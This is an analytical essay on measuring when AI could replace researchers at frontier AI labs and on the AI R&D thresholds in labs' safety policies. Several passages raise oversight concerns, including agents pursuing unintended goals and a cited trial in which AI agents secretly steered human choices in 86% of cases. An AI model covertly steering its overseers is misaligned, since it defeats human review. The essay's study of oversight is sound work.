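# Measuring when AI can replace the researchers inside frontier AI labs

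## How a frontier AI lab produces progress

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data to write, solve problems and operate computers. New models come out of research and development (R&D), which people did almost entirely by themselves until a few years ago. Models now do part of it. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), found that frontier labs already use their best models, often before the public has access to those models, to help build better ones. OpenAI has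 announced that it wants a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Whether AI can replace the researchers inside frontier AI labs depends on what AI can do, what the researchers do, and what else goes into making a better model.

### From an idea to a released model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the company's use of its own models, divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee the training of models. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. The same person often does some of both.

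One example of a small improvement is a change to how a language model represents the order of tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up its text. A common technique, rotary position embedding (RoPE), represents order by rotating the numbers that stand for each token, at a set of fixed frequencies. *LeRoPE* (2026) tests whether a model does better if it learns those frequencies during training.

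Researchers first choose a question, and each idea they pursue takes people and machines away from others. They then design the experiment, deciding what to compare the new method with, how large the test models should be, and how to score them. The usual score is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Someone then writes the code and runs it on a cluster of specialized chips. Testing every idea at full size would cost far too much, so researchers train a series of smaller models of increasing size, called a "scaling ladder", once with the old method and once with the new one. They then compare the two curves of loss against computing power.

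The result can overstate an idea's value. In *LeRoPE*, neighboring rungs of the ladder differ by a factor of ten or more in computing power, and the paper notes that drawing straight lines between points so far apart overestimates the benefit. A gain may also shrink at larger sizes, or overlap with one the lab already gets from another change. If the idea still looks worthwhile, engineers merge it with other changes into the recipe for a large training run. The lab then trains the resulting model further on particular skills, tests it and, if all goes well, releases it.

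### Labor, compute and data

This cycle's three inputs are research labor, experiment compute and data. Research labor is the thinking, coding, planning and judging that goes into improving models, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiment compute is the computing power a lab uses to test ideas, excluding what it uses for final training runs and serving customers. Data is the text, images, worked problems and practice tasks that models learn from.

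Public discussion of AI's cost tends to focus on final training runs, so the compute used for experiments is easy to overlook. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. About 10% of that, or $500 million, went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments at various scales, basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data (training data generated by models).

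These figures do not mean that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments, since generating data is a separate use. They also measure spending rather than calculations, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. The OpenAI total is rough because Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, took it from press reports on investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of the year.

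Some inputs can also be used to produce others. For example, AI labor and the computing power to run it can produce data. One lab employee at the CSET workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model learns by trial and error. He could not have made nearly so many by himself.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

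Labs compare improvements as different as a new position encoding and a better way of selecting data by their compute multiplier. This is the computing power the old method needs divided by what the new method needs to reach the same model performance. If RoPE needed 5% more compute to match the learnable version, the learnable version's multiplier would be 1.05. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applies the same measure to data, scoring ways of choosing training documents by the compute each saves compared with no filtering.

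Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers found so far. Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it has three times as much compute and its methods are twice as efficient, so it can train a model with six times as much effective compute.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 100 | 300 |
| Multiplier from better methods | 1 | 2 |
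| Effective compute | 100 | 600 |

The new model should perform about as well as one trained with last year's methods on 600 units of compute. Effective compute has grown sixfold, and on a logarithmic scale the extra chips account for 61% of the growth and the better methods for 39%. The lab could instead have used its new methods to reproduce last year's model with 50 units. Research labor affects effective compute mainly through the multiplier from better methods, while training compute depends largely on money and chips.

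The multiplier may not be the same at small and large scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of scale, f(C), so that training with the new method on C/f(C) units of compute matches training with the old method on C units. In the paper's comparison, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one.

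Gains from separate improvements also don't simply multiply. One set of improvements should have given a 21.7-fold gain, based on tests of each one alone, but gave 7.9-fold when combined. The test models were tiny by the standards of a frontier lab, at under 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the exact figures may not carry over. But any lab has to judge which small results to trust, because small experiments are an imperfect guide to large runs.

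### The people who choose the direction

That judgement sets a lab's elite researchers apart. At Anthropic, junior staff carry out tasks that others have specified, more experienced staff work out how to reach a goal they are given, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. Toner and colleagues likewise count prioritizing among research ideas and allocating compute among the tasks of a research scientist. The elite are the small group whose choices of this kind direct budgets much larger than their salaries. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure covers more than research, but 1% of it is still about $100 million.

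This kind of skill appears to be gaining relative value as AI takes over more of the implementation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation.

It is less clear how much progress depends on a few people's choices. Anthropic's essay argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, as labs scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Gundlach and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. They estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a new rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data account for 88% of efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their estimate relies on extrapolation from small models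 and leaves out training after the initial run, so it is far from conclusive. The two views are also compatible, since an AI system without good judgement about research direction might keep a lab progressing at nearly full speed for a year and still miss the idea that mattered most over a decade.

### Capability, labor uplift and acceleration

Claims about AI in research often conflate whether AI can do the work, whether it makes researchers more productive, and whether models improve faster as a result.

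Capability is what AI can do on a given piece of work. With each model release, Anthropic asks its model Claude to speed up code that trains a small AI model, with the goal and the correctness checks fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The result is superhuman, but it covers one well-specified task, and Anthropic cautions against reading it as a speedup of real training.

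Labor uplift is the factor by which AI raises the effective research labor of a lab's staff. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives a low-confidence guess of only about 1.55 times.

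Acceleration is how many times faster model capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. The evaluation nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks studying acceleration at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew largely on evidence that Anthropic then redacted. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

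None of these quantities can stand in for another. A model may write code superbly while its output waits for a person to review it, in which case capability rises faster than uplift. Researchers may get through their own work much faster and then wait for chips, in which case uplift exceeds acceleration. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, illustrates the size of this last gap with a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

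R&D speedup = (labor uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, an uplift of 2.83 gives a speedup of only 1.77. The exponents are far from settled. For a fourfold uplift, the same formula gives a speedup of 2.1, while the Redwood Research post gives 1.75. Acceleration can also come from sources other than AI, such as more staff or chips. Kwa estimates that the current yearly tripling of compute alone multiplies research input by about 1.6.

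### Why anyone wants a threshold

Companies, governments and forecasters want to know when AI could take over this work mainly because the research produces better AI. If AI systems speed up the research, more capable systems arrive sooner, and those may speed it up further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models this loop compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. Safety measures, laws and public understanding would have to keep up with that pace.

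The other reason is oversight. Toner and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the research, people will see less of it in a form they can follow and have less time to review it, while competition pushes companies to automate anyway. Staff would find it harder to notice a dangerous capability or a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Outsiders would find it harder still, since the strongest systems might exist only inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public figures on how much R&D AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute.

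A threshold set at complete automation could come too late for either purpose. METR (2026) objected in its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before complete automation.

The CSET workshop brought together people from frontier labs, government, academia and civil society, and they agreed on more than one might expect. There was broad consensus that a runaway acceleration, or "intelligence explosion", is possible and warrants preparation now. Participants also agreed that better indicators would be highly valuable. They disagreed widely on how likely such an outcome is, and Toner and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different pictures of how automation proceeds:

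- **Explosion:** AI automates a growing share of the work, and its boost to productivity climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
- **Fizzle:** automation spreads in the same way, but each further advance demands so much more input that capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks resist automation, and they cap the overall pace however fast everything else becomes. The name comes from a rule in computer science about speeding up only part of a system.
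- **Expanding pie:** progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

More data may not decide between these pictures, because each camp can explain away awkward evidence. If models fail at a simple task, those who expect fast progress can blame poor software tools that someone will soon fix. If models master many tasks, those who expect slow progress can reply that these were the easiest to specify and check. METR's later estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic also fits both pictures, since the pace would double early in an explosion and could also double before a lab reaches an Amdahl bottleneck.

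## What it means for AI to replace a lab's researchers

A lab that improves its models twice as fast with AI's help may still depend completely on its people. One way to measure that dependence is to ask how much its progress would slow without them. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) supposes that the leading AI company fires all its members of technical staff, the usual job title for its researchers and engineers. If the company's progress on relevant benchmarks then slows by less than 25%, AI R&D counts as fully automated. Cotra, who works at METR, calls the 25% figure arbitrary.

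This thought experiment is the removal test. A lab that passes it has reached full substitution: it could lose all its human researchers and keep nearly the same rate of technical progress. The quantity that matters is the share of progress lost:

loss without people = 1 − (pace with AI alone ÷ pace with people and AI together)

Full substitution requires that removing the researchers would slow the lab by less than 25%. The baseline is the lab's pace at the time, with AI already helping, so the test is harder to pass than it may appear. Suppose a lab moves five times as fast as it did in 2023, and without its researchers would move three times as fast as it did in 2023. Removing them would slow the lab by 40%, so AI fails the test even though it would outpace the whole 2023 lab on its own.

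### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra describes three milestones, called adequacy, parity and supremacy. She applies each to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI systems.

AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can make any progress there without people. In every major sector so far, removing all the people would have cut output by 100%. In farming, for example, Cotra estimates that giving up modern machinery would cut yields by well over 90%, but the machines would produce nothing on their own. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. A large contribution from AI therefore doesn't prove that AI could work alone.

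Parity comes when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people. People may still be better at many important tasks, but their labor as a whole matters less than the AI's. At supremacy, progress would be faster without people. Cotra compares this to chess, where a human partner now only hinders a computer.

The invented figures below show how these milestones relate to full substitution. A lab with people and no AI has a pace of 1.

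| Stage | AI alone | People and AI | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Adequacy | 0.1 | 2 | 95% | 50% |
| Parity | 1.5 | 4 | 63% | 75% |
| Full substitution | 8 | 10 | 20% | 90% |
| Supremacy | 11 | 10 | −10% (a gain) | 90% |

The top row describes a lab where AI doubles the pace of work but the work stalls without people. Such a lab falls short of even the lowest milestone. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic can't show whether a lab has reached adequacy, because it measures what AI adds to people's work.

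Cotra places her 25% point somewhat beyond parity. A lab would probably reach parity first, but the definitions don't guarantee it. If progress depended almost entirely on computing power, losing the people might slow a lab by 20% and losing the AI by only 10%. The lab would then pass the removal test without having reached parity.

In April 2026, Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that if teams of AI agents had to take over everything, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. Nobody would easily notice if AI had reached adequacy, since no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later,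 and supremacy within another year.

The production milestones are less relevant to replacing a lab's researchers, because a lab could replace all of them and still rely on people to build its chips and power plants. These milestones are also more disputed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra argues that AI able to sustain and expand itself without people is nearly imminent, while Timothy B. Lee of the publication Understanding AI believes it might never happen.

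### Other definitions of the same point

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research group Forethought, use the term ASARA for AI that can fully automate AI research. They acknowledge that "full automation" is vague, since a company could replace each person with one slightly better system or with a million far better ones. They therefore stipulate that ASARA can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much research labor. An AI workforce only as productive as the staff it replaced could pass the removal test and still fall far short of ASARA.

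The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its definitions on what a company would prefer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which arrives roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This resembles Cotra's parity, except that the human team is stronger. The group's "Automated Coder" similarly arrives when the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At either point, people might still add a great deal to what AI could do alone.

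OpenAI's goals are more modest. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said in October 2025 that an "intern-level AI research assistant" was plausible by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the intern goal reached on September 6. It defines an intern as a system that handles clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work.

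That definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also reported 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

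The automated researcher that OpenAI plans for 2028 would advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). OpenAI describes it as working under human supervision, so it would not necessarily replace human researchers entirely. It could do the work of an excellent researcher but still depend on people to choose its projects.

### Capability and authority

The removal test concerns what AI could do if people left, which is separate from whether a company actually lets AI run its research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, covers both. It uses "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of a company's R&D to AI agents, and divides handoff into execution, review and decision-making.

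Execution is work such as writing research code and preparing training data. Review means checking the quality of other agents' work and watching them for harmful behavior. Decision-making includes setting direction by choosing research questions and experiments. It also includes authorizing steps that would do serious or lasting damage if they were wrong, such as starting an expensive training run, releasing a model or weakening oversight of AI agents. Handoff is complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do all three kinds of work without human involvement.

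A lab could therefore reach full substitution without completing handoff. For example, its AI might be able to run everything while people still decide which projects go ahead and which models the company releases. The lab would pass the removal test because its progress would continue without those people. If waiting for their approval causes delays, the lab may also have reached supremacy, since removing them would speed up the research. The lab might have good reasons to accept those delays.

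AI agents can also gain authority before they are capable enough to use it well. For example, a company under competitive pressure might let agents choose its experiments too early, which would slow its progress. No person would be in charge of those choices, but the company would still need its researchers.

People can have formal authority over decisions that AI agents are really making, because, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, they may simply approve whatever the agents propose. In a trial they cite, participants chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favor in 86% of cases. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents probably changed a smaller share of the decisions. To test whether people at a lab are really evaluating what they approve, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the agents' own and counting how many of the flawed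 ones are rejected.

### What the definitions leave open

The definitions differ in the standard AI has to meet and in the role they leave for people.

| Definition | Standard for AI | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's full automation | The leading company keeps more than 75% of its pace | No technical staff |
| ASARA | 30 equally capable systems per researcher, at 30 times human speed | No human bottlenecks |
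| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company prefers AI alone to the world's best researchers without AI | People may still be useful |
| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined tasks, some lasting a few days | People direct the work |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Advances deep learning and alignment | People supervise |
| Complete handoff | All execution, review and decisions | None |

None of them specifies every detail that could change the result, such as which people leave. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects. If only the people who design experiments left, the remaining engineers could supply much of the missing judgement. Cotra removes all technical staff, but executives would stay and could keep setting priorities. The company could also keep reading papers by researchers elsewhere, so passing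 the test would not show that AI research as a whole could continue without people.

The removal also needs a duration. A lab might make progress for a few weeks by running experiments its staff had already planned, which would make AI look more capable than it is. But a lab organized around people might do badly in the first month and recover once its agents had new ways of working. A year seems a reasonable compromise. It is long enough for most of the old plans to run out, though probably too short to show whether AI can produce the rare ideas that change the field.

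The comparison also depends on computing power. Cotra doesn't specify whether the company may spend its former employees' salaries on more chips. AI agents need computing power to run, so a larger AI workforce can leave less of it for the experiments it designs. Davidson and Houlden hold experiment compute constant, but their model leaves out the trade-off between running AI researchers and running experiments. A fair removal test would keep the lab's total budget and total supply of chips the same, and let the AI decide how to divide them.

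The definitions also use different human baselines. Cotra's baseline is the same company at the same moment, with people and AI working together. Lifland and colleagues compare AI with the best human team working without any AI. Davidson and Houlden measure the resulting speedup against the pace of software progress between 2020 and 2024. AI could easily outperform a 2024 team and still contribute less than people and AI working together in 2027. Comparisons with unaided people also become more hypothetical each year, as fewer labs have anyone who still works without AI.

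### When AI is expensive or merely average

Suppose AI can replace everyone at a lab but costs more than they did. The lab passes the removal test, which as Cotra words it measures only pace. Whether the lab has a Superhuman AI Researcher is less clear, since a company's preference for AI over people would presumably depend on the price. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was already using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day, or more than $1.75 million over 250 working days.

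Holding the lab's budget fixed resolves most of this. If AI labor is too expensive, the lab can afford fewer experiments and its progress slows, so the cost counts against AI in the removal test. Forecasters should still state whether they mean that AI can do the work at any price or within the lab's existing budget.

A lab whose AI matches its researchers' average output but never their best ideas is harder to judge. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that two big changes account for most past efficiency gains, such a lab could lose less than 25% of its pace in the first year and far more over a decade. A single good year would then not prove that AI can fully replace the lab's researchers.

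Estimates of how much the best researchers matter vary. Two of the AI Futures Project's forecasters value the best researchers' research taste, or judgement, at about four times the median researcher's. Davidson and Houlden expect the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. They also report an estimate from AI 2027, an earlier forecasting scenario, that AI would speed up progress fivefold if it matched top people only at coding, and 417-fold if it matched the best researchers. The exact numbers are guesses, but a definition of replacement that doesn't specify whether AI must match the median researcher or the best could cover both cases.

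Davidson and Houlden's definition has this problem. They describe ASARA as probably closer to AI that matches top programmers but has weaker research taste. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the acceleration would start from systems matching top human experts in every part of AI R&D. The removal test doesn't require a choice between the median and best researchers, because it removes the whole team, including its strongest members. But the test must last long enough for their absence to matter.

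### Whether full substitution is the right threshold

The main argument for using full substitution as the threshold is that it completes a feedback loop. While a lab needs people, it can increase its research labor only as fast as it can hire them or make them more productive. Once AI can do all the work, improving the AI also adds research labor, because the lab can run more copies or faster ones. That labor improves the software further, which adds still more labor. Davidson and Houlden model this by making research labor proportional to the level of software. Progress speeds up only if the gains from extra labor outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and limited computing power may weaken the effect.

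Partial automation can run the same loop, but more weakly, because people slow it down. Pistillo and colleagues argue that once a company has automated most of its research, the steps people still perform limit its speed, so automating each further step gives a larger speedup than the one before. If they are right, the last few human tasks matter far more than their share of the work suggests, and a lab at 95% automation may be very different from one at 100%.

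But large effects could come well before that. Cotra expects a massive acceleration at parity, when a lab would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands, even though people might still do many important tasks better. Davidson and Houlden similarly argue that if ASARA could speed up software progress 30-fold, earlier systems might already have sped it up tenfold. In a version of their model where AI's contribution starts at 10% and grows over five years, there was still about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one. The chance of ten years in one rose from 17% to 32%, which they attribute mainly to that version's more favorable assumptions.

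Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) describes one way this could happen. Much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed it up a lot. AI could fill that role, working unaided on tasks that might take a human months, while people supplied the ideas. In early 2026, Redwood Research thought AI was at least several years from matching top experts' taste. The AI Futures Project later cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research tasks with checkable answers.

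The objection does show that full substitution shouldn't be the only warning sign. Pistillo and colleagues note that agents pursuing the wrong goals could already do damage inside a company that still employs all its researchers. A lab progressing at three times its old pace could also get ahead of its own safety work, whether people or AI did the research. Measures of pace are better suited to detecting that second problem than measures of substitution.

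Making sense of forecasts still requires a sharp definition of full substitution. Cotra observes that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median estimate. In early 2026, Redwood Research put the chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 at slightly less than 30%. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. METR's new evidence explains some of the difference. Different definitions may also contribute, since a company could prefer AI to the best human team while people still added a lot. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows development down, so theirs is partly a forecast of what would be technically possible.

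Vague terms can make companies' plans sound more alike than they are. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an AI researcher that works under human supervision, which would not be complete handoff as Pistillo and colleagues define it. Yet they cite OpenAI's September announcement as one of two sources for their claim that frontier companies expect to complete handoff between 2027 and 2028.

Even with a precise definition, full substitution would be hard to observe, because no leading company would remove its whole technical staff to test it. A company could instead take people out of one line of research for several months and compare it with similar projects that kept their researchers. Full substitution may well appear first in individual lines of research. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task, because a few projects could be running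 without people while people were still involved in most of the company's work.

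## The thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already include thresholds for AI that can automate or speed up AI research. These policies list capabilities that could make a model dangerous and describe what the company will do once a model has them. Each company writes its own policy, judges whether its models have reached a threshold, and can change the wording.

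### Anthropic's threshold

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, AI can reach the threshold for automated R&D in either of two ways.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if its models can substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This resembles the removal test but is more lenient about cost. If a lab paid its researchers $1 billion a year and AI could do their work for $4 billion, the AI would meet the threshold. On a fixed budget, though, the lab would have $3 billion less for experiments, and its pace could fall by more than a quarter.

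The other is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic would have to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the higher of two rates:

- the rate it would expect now if AI were not contributing significantly to R&D
- the fastest rate it has seen without significant AI contributions, over at least three model generations

It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation rather than from more staff, more computing power or higher general productivity. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

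Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic stresses that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity.

Crossing the threshold would not automatically oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its plans include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, AI checks of those logs for problems, and regular tests of how its models behave. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause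 one by themselves.

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the case where some competitors are close behind and careless, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

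### From an entry-level researcher to a doubled pace

Anthropic's earlier thresholds started much lower. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) had two levels for AI research. AI would reach the first, AI R&D-4, once it could do everything a junior, remote Anthropic researcher does. At that level, the policy required Anthropic to have security against theft by non-state attackers and to make a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks from models with the wrong goals.

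AI would reach the second threshold, AI R&D-5, if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year by multiplying the yearly gains from more training compute (4.2-fold), better algorithms (2.8-fold) and improvements made after the main training run (3-fold, an informal guess). Two years of such growth is 35 squared, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year. Once AI reached it, Anthropic would need at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the model.

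The entry-level threshold became hard to judge as models approached it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that this was getting harder to establish with confidence and took more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the wider rewrite, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as the end of a pledge to stop training when a model crossed a threshold and the company could not be certain of its safety. Anthropic also said it found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid. It therefore had reasons to change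 both the test and its consequences, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to dropping the entry-level threshold.

Anthropic revised the remaining threshold twice more within five months. The February wording, about compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, could be read as a claim about researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that the threshold referred to the pace of progress in overall capabilities, compared with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. In July, it added the comparison with the fastest pace it had observed.

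The July change can determine whether a lab crosses the threshold. Suppose a lab's fastest sustained pace before AI helped much was 10 units a year. Improvements have since become harder to find, so the lab would now manage only 6 without AI, but it manages 13 with AI. That pace would cross the April threshold of 12 (twice 6) but fall well short of the July threshold of 20 (twice 10).

Anthropic made the change to settle this kind of case. The company reasons that if AI is mainly offsetting a slowdown, progress may continue at a steady rate. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The argument is reasonable for a threshold about runaway growth, but it means that a lab could depend on AI for more than half its progress without crossing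 the threshold.

In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic-acceleration threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes this statement and argues that the company has already crossed the threshold, citing METR's finding of a roughly doubled pace. The statement is weaker than a formal finding under the policy, because companies have legal reasons to warn investors about events that may never happen. But it is unusual for a risk warning because it describes a threshold that the company itself wrote four months earlier.

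### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research ...", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI R&D, and OpenAI gives two signs of it:

- **Leading indicator:** a superhuman research-scientist agent.
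- **Lagging indicator:** a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to just four weeks.

At the High threshold, the framework calls for stronger security controls. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's policy because it does not depend on what competitors do, although OpenAI decides what the Critical standard is.

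OpenAI's framework has the same halt rule for Critical cybersecurity capabilities. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, 2026, reports that the company's Astra model had become the first to reach that level and sets out stronger safeguards for releasing it. Reaching Critical led to more precautions rather than a lasting stop, which suggests how the rule might work in practice for other categories.

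These definitions date from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was preparing another version and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it improved its safeguards.

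OpenAI is also working toward something close to its own Critical level. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. If that researcher were better than human scientists, it would meet the Critical level's leading indicator even with people supervising it.

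### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and has separate ones for automating machine-learning research and for accelerating it. The forecasting service FutureSearch reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results, lists both as "CCL not reached". In October 2026, FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing before the end of 2027 at roughly 31%.

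The company has framed the danger somewhat differently from its rivals. Its 2025 description, quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), emphasizes the misuse of models that speed up AI progress and the unsafe spread of the powerful models that result. OpenAI, by contrast, is mainly concerned that rapid progress could overwhelm its own oversight.

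### Capability thresholds and pace thresholds

Most of these thresholds concern either what AI can do or how fast progress goes.

| Policy | What AI can do | How fast progress goes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Automate an entry-level remote researcher's work | Two average years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Twice the higher of two baseline rates, plausibly because of AI |
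| OpenAI, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time |
| Google DeepMind | Automate machine-learning research | Accelerate machine-learning research |

OpenAI's High level fits neither column well. It measures how much a model helps researchers, which is labor uplift.

A lab could meet a capability threshold without progressing any faster. Suppose its AI can do everything its 1,000 researchers do, equally well and equally fast, at three times the cost. That satisfies Anthropic's replacement condition. But if the lab was already waiting for chips to run its experiments, it would still have to wait after replacing the researchers with AI. Running more copies of the AI might help only a little.

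The reverse can happen in a lab where AI writes and debugs all the code. Its researchers test far more ideas and its models improve twice as fast, but people still choose every experiment, and work would stall if they left. Anthropic may be a real example. Cotra believes its pace has already doubled because of AI, though in April she doubted that AI could keep research going on its own for more than a few weeks.

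Anthropic and OpenAI both treat meeting either a capability threshold or a pace threshold as sufficient. AI might be capable of replacing researchers before a company lets it do so, in which case the capability threshold can be met before the pace changes. The pace threshold can be met even when the AI causing the acceleration has obvious gaps in its skills.

### The choice of baseline

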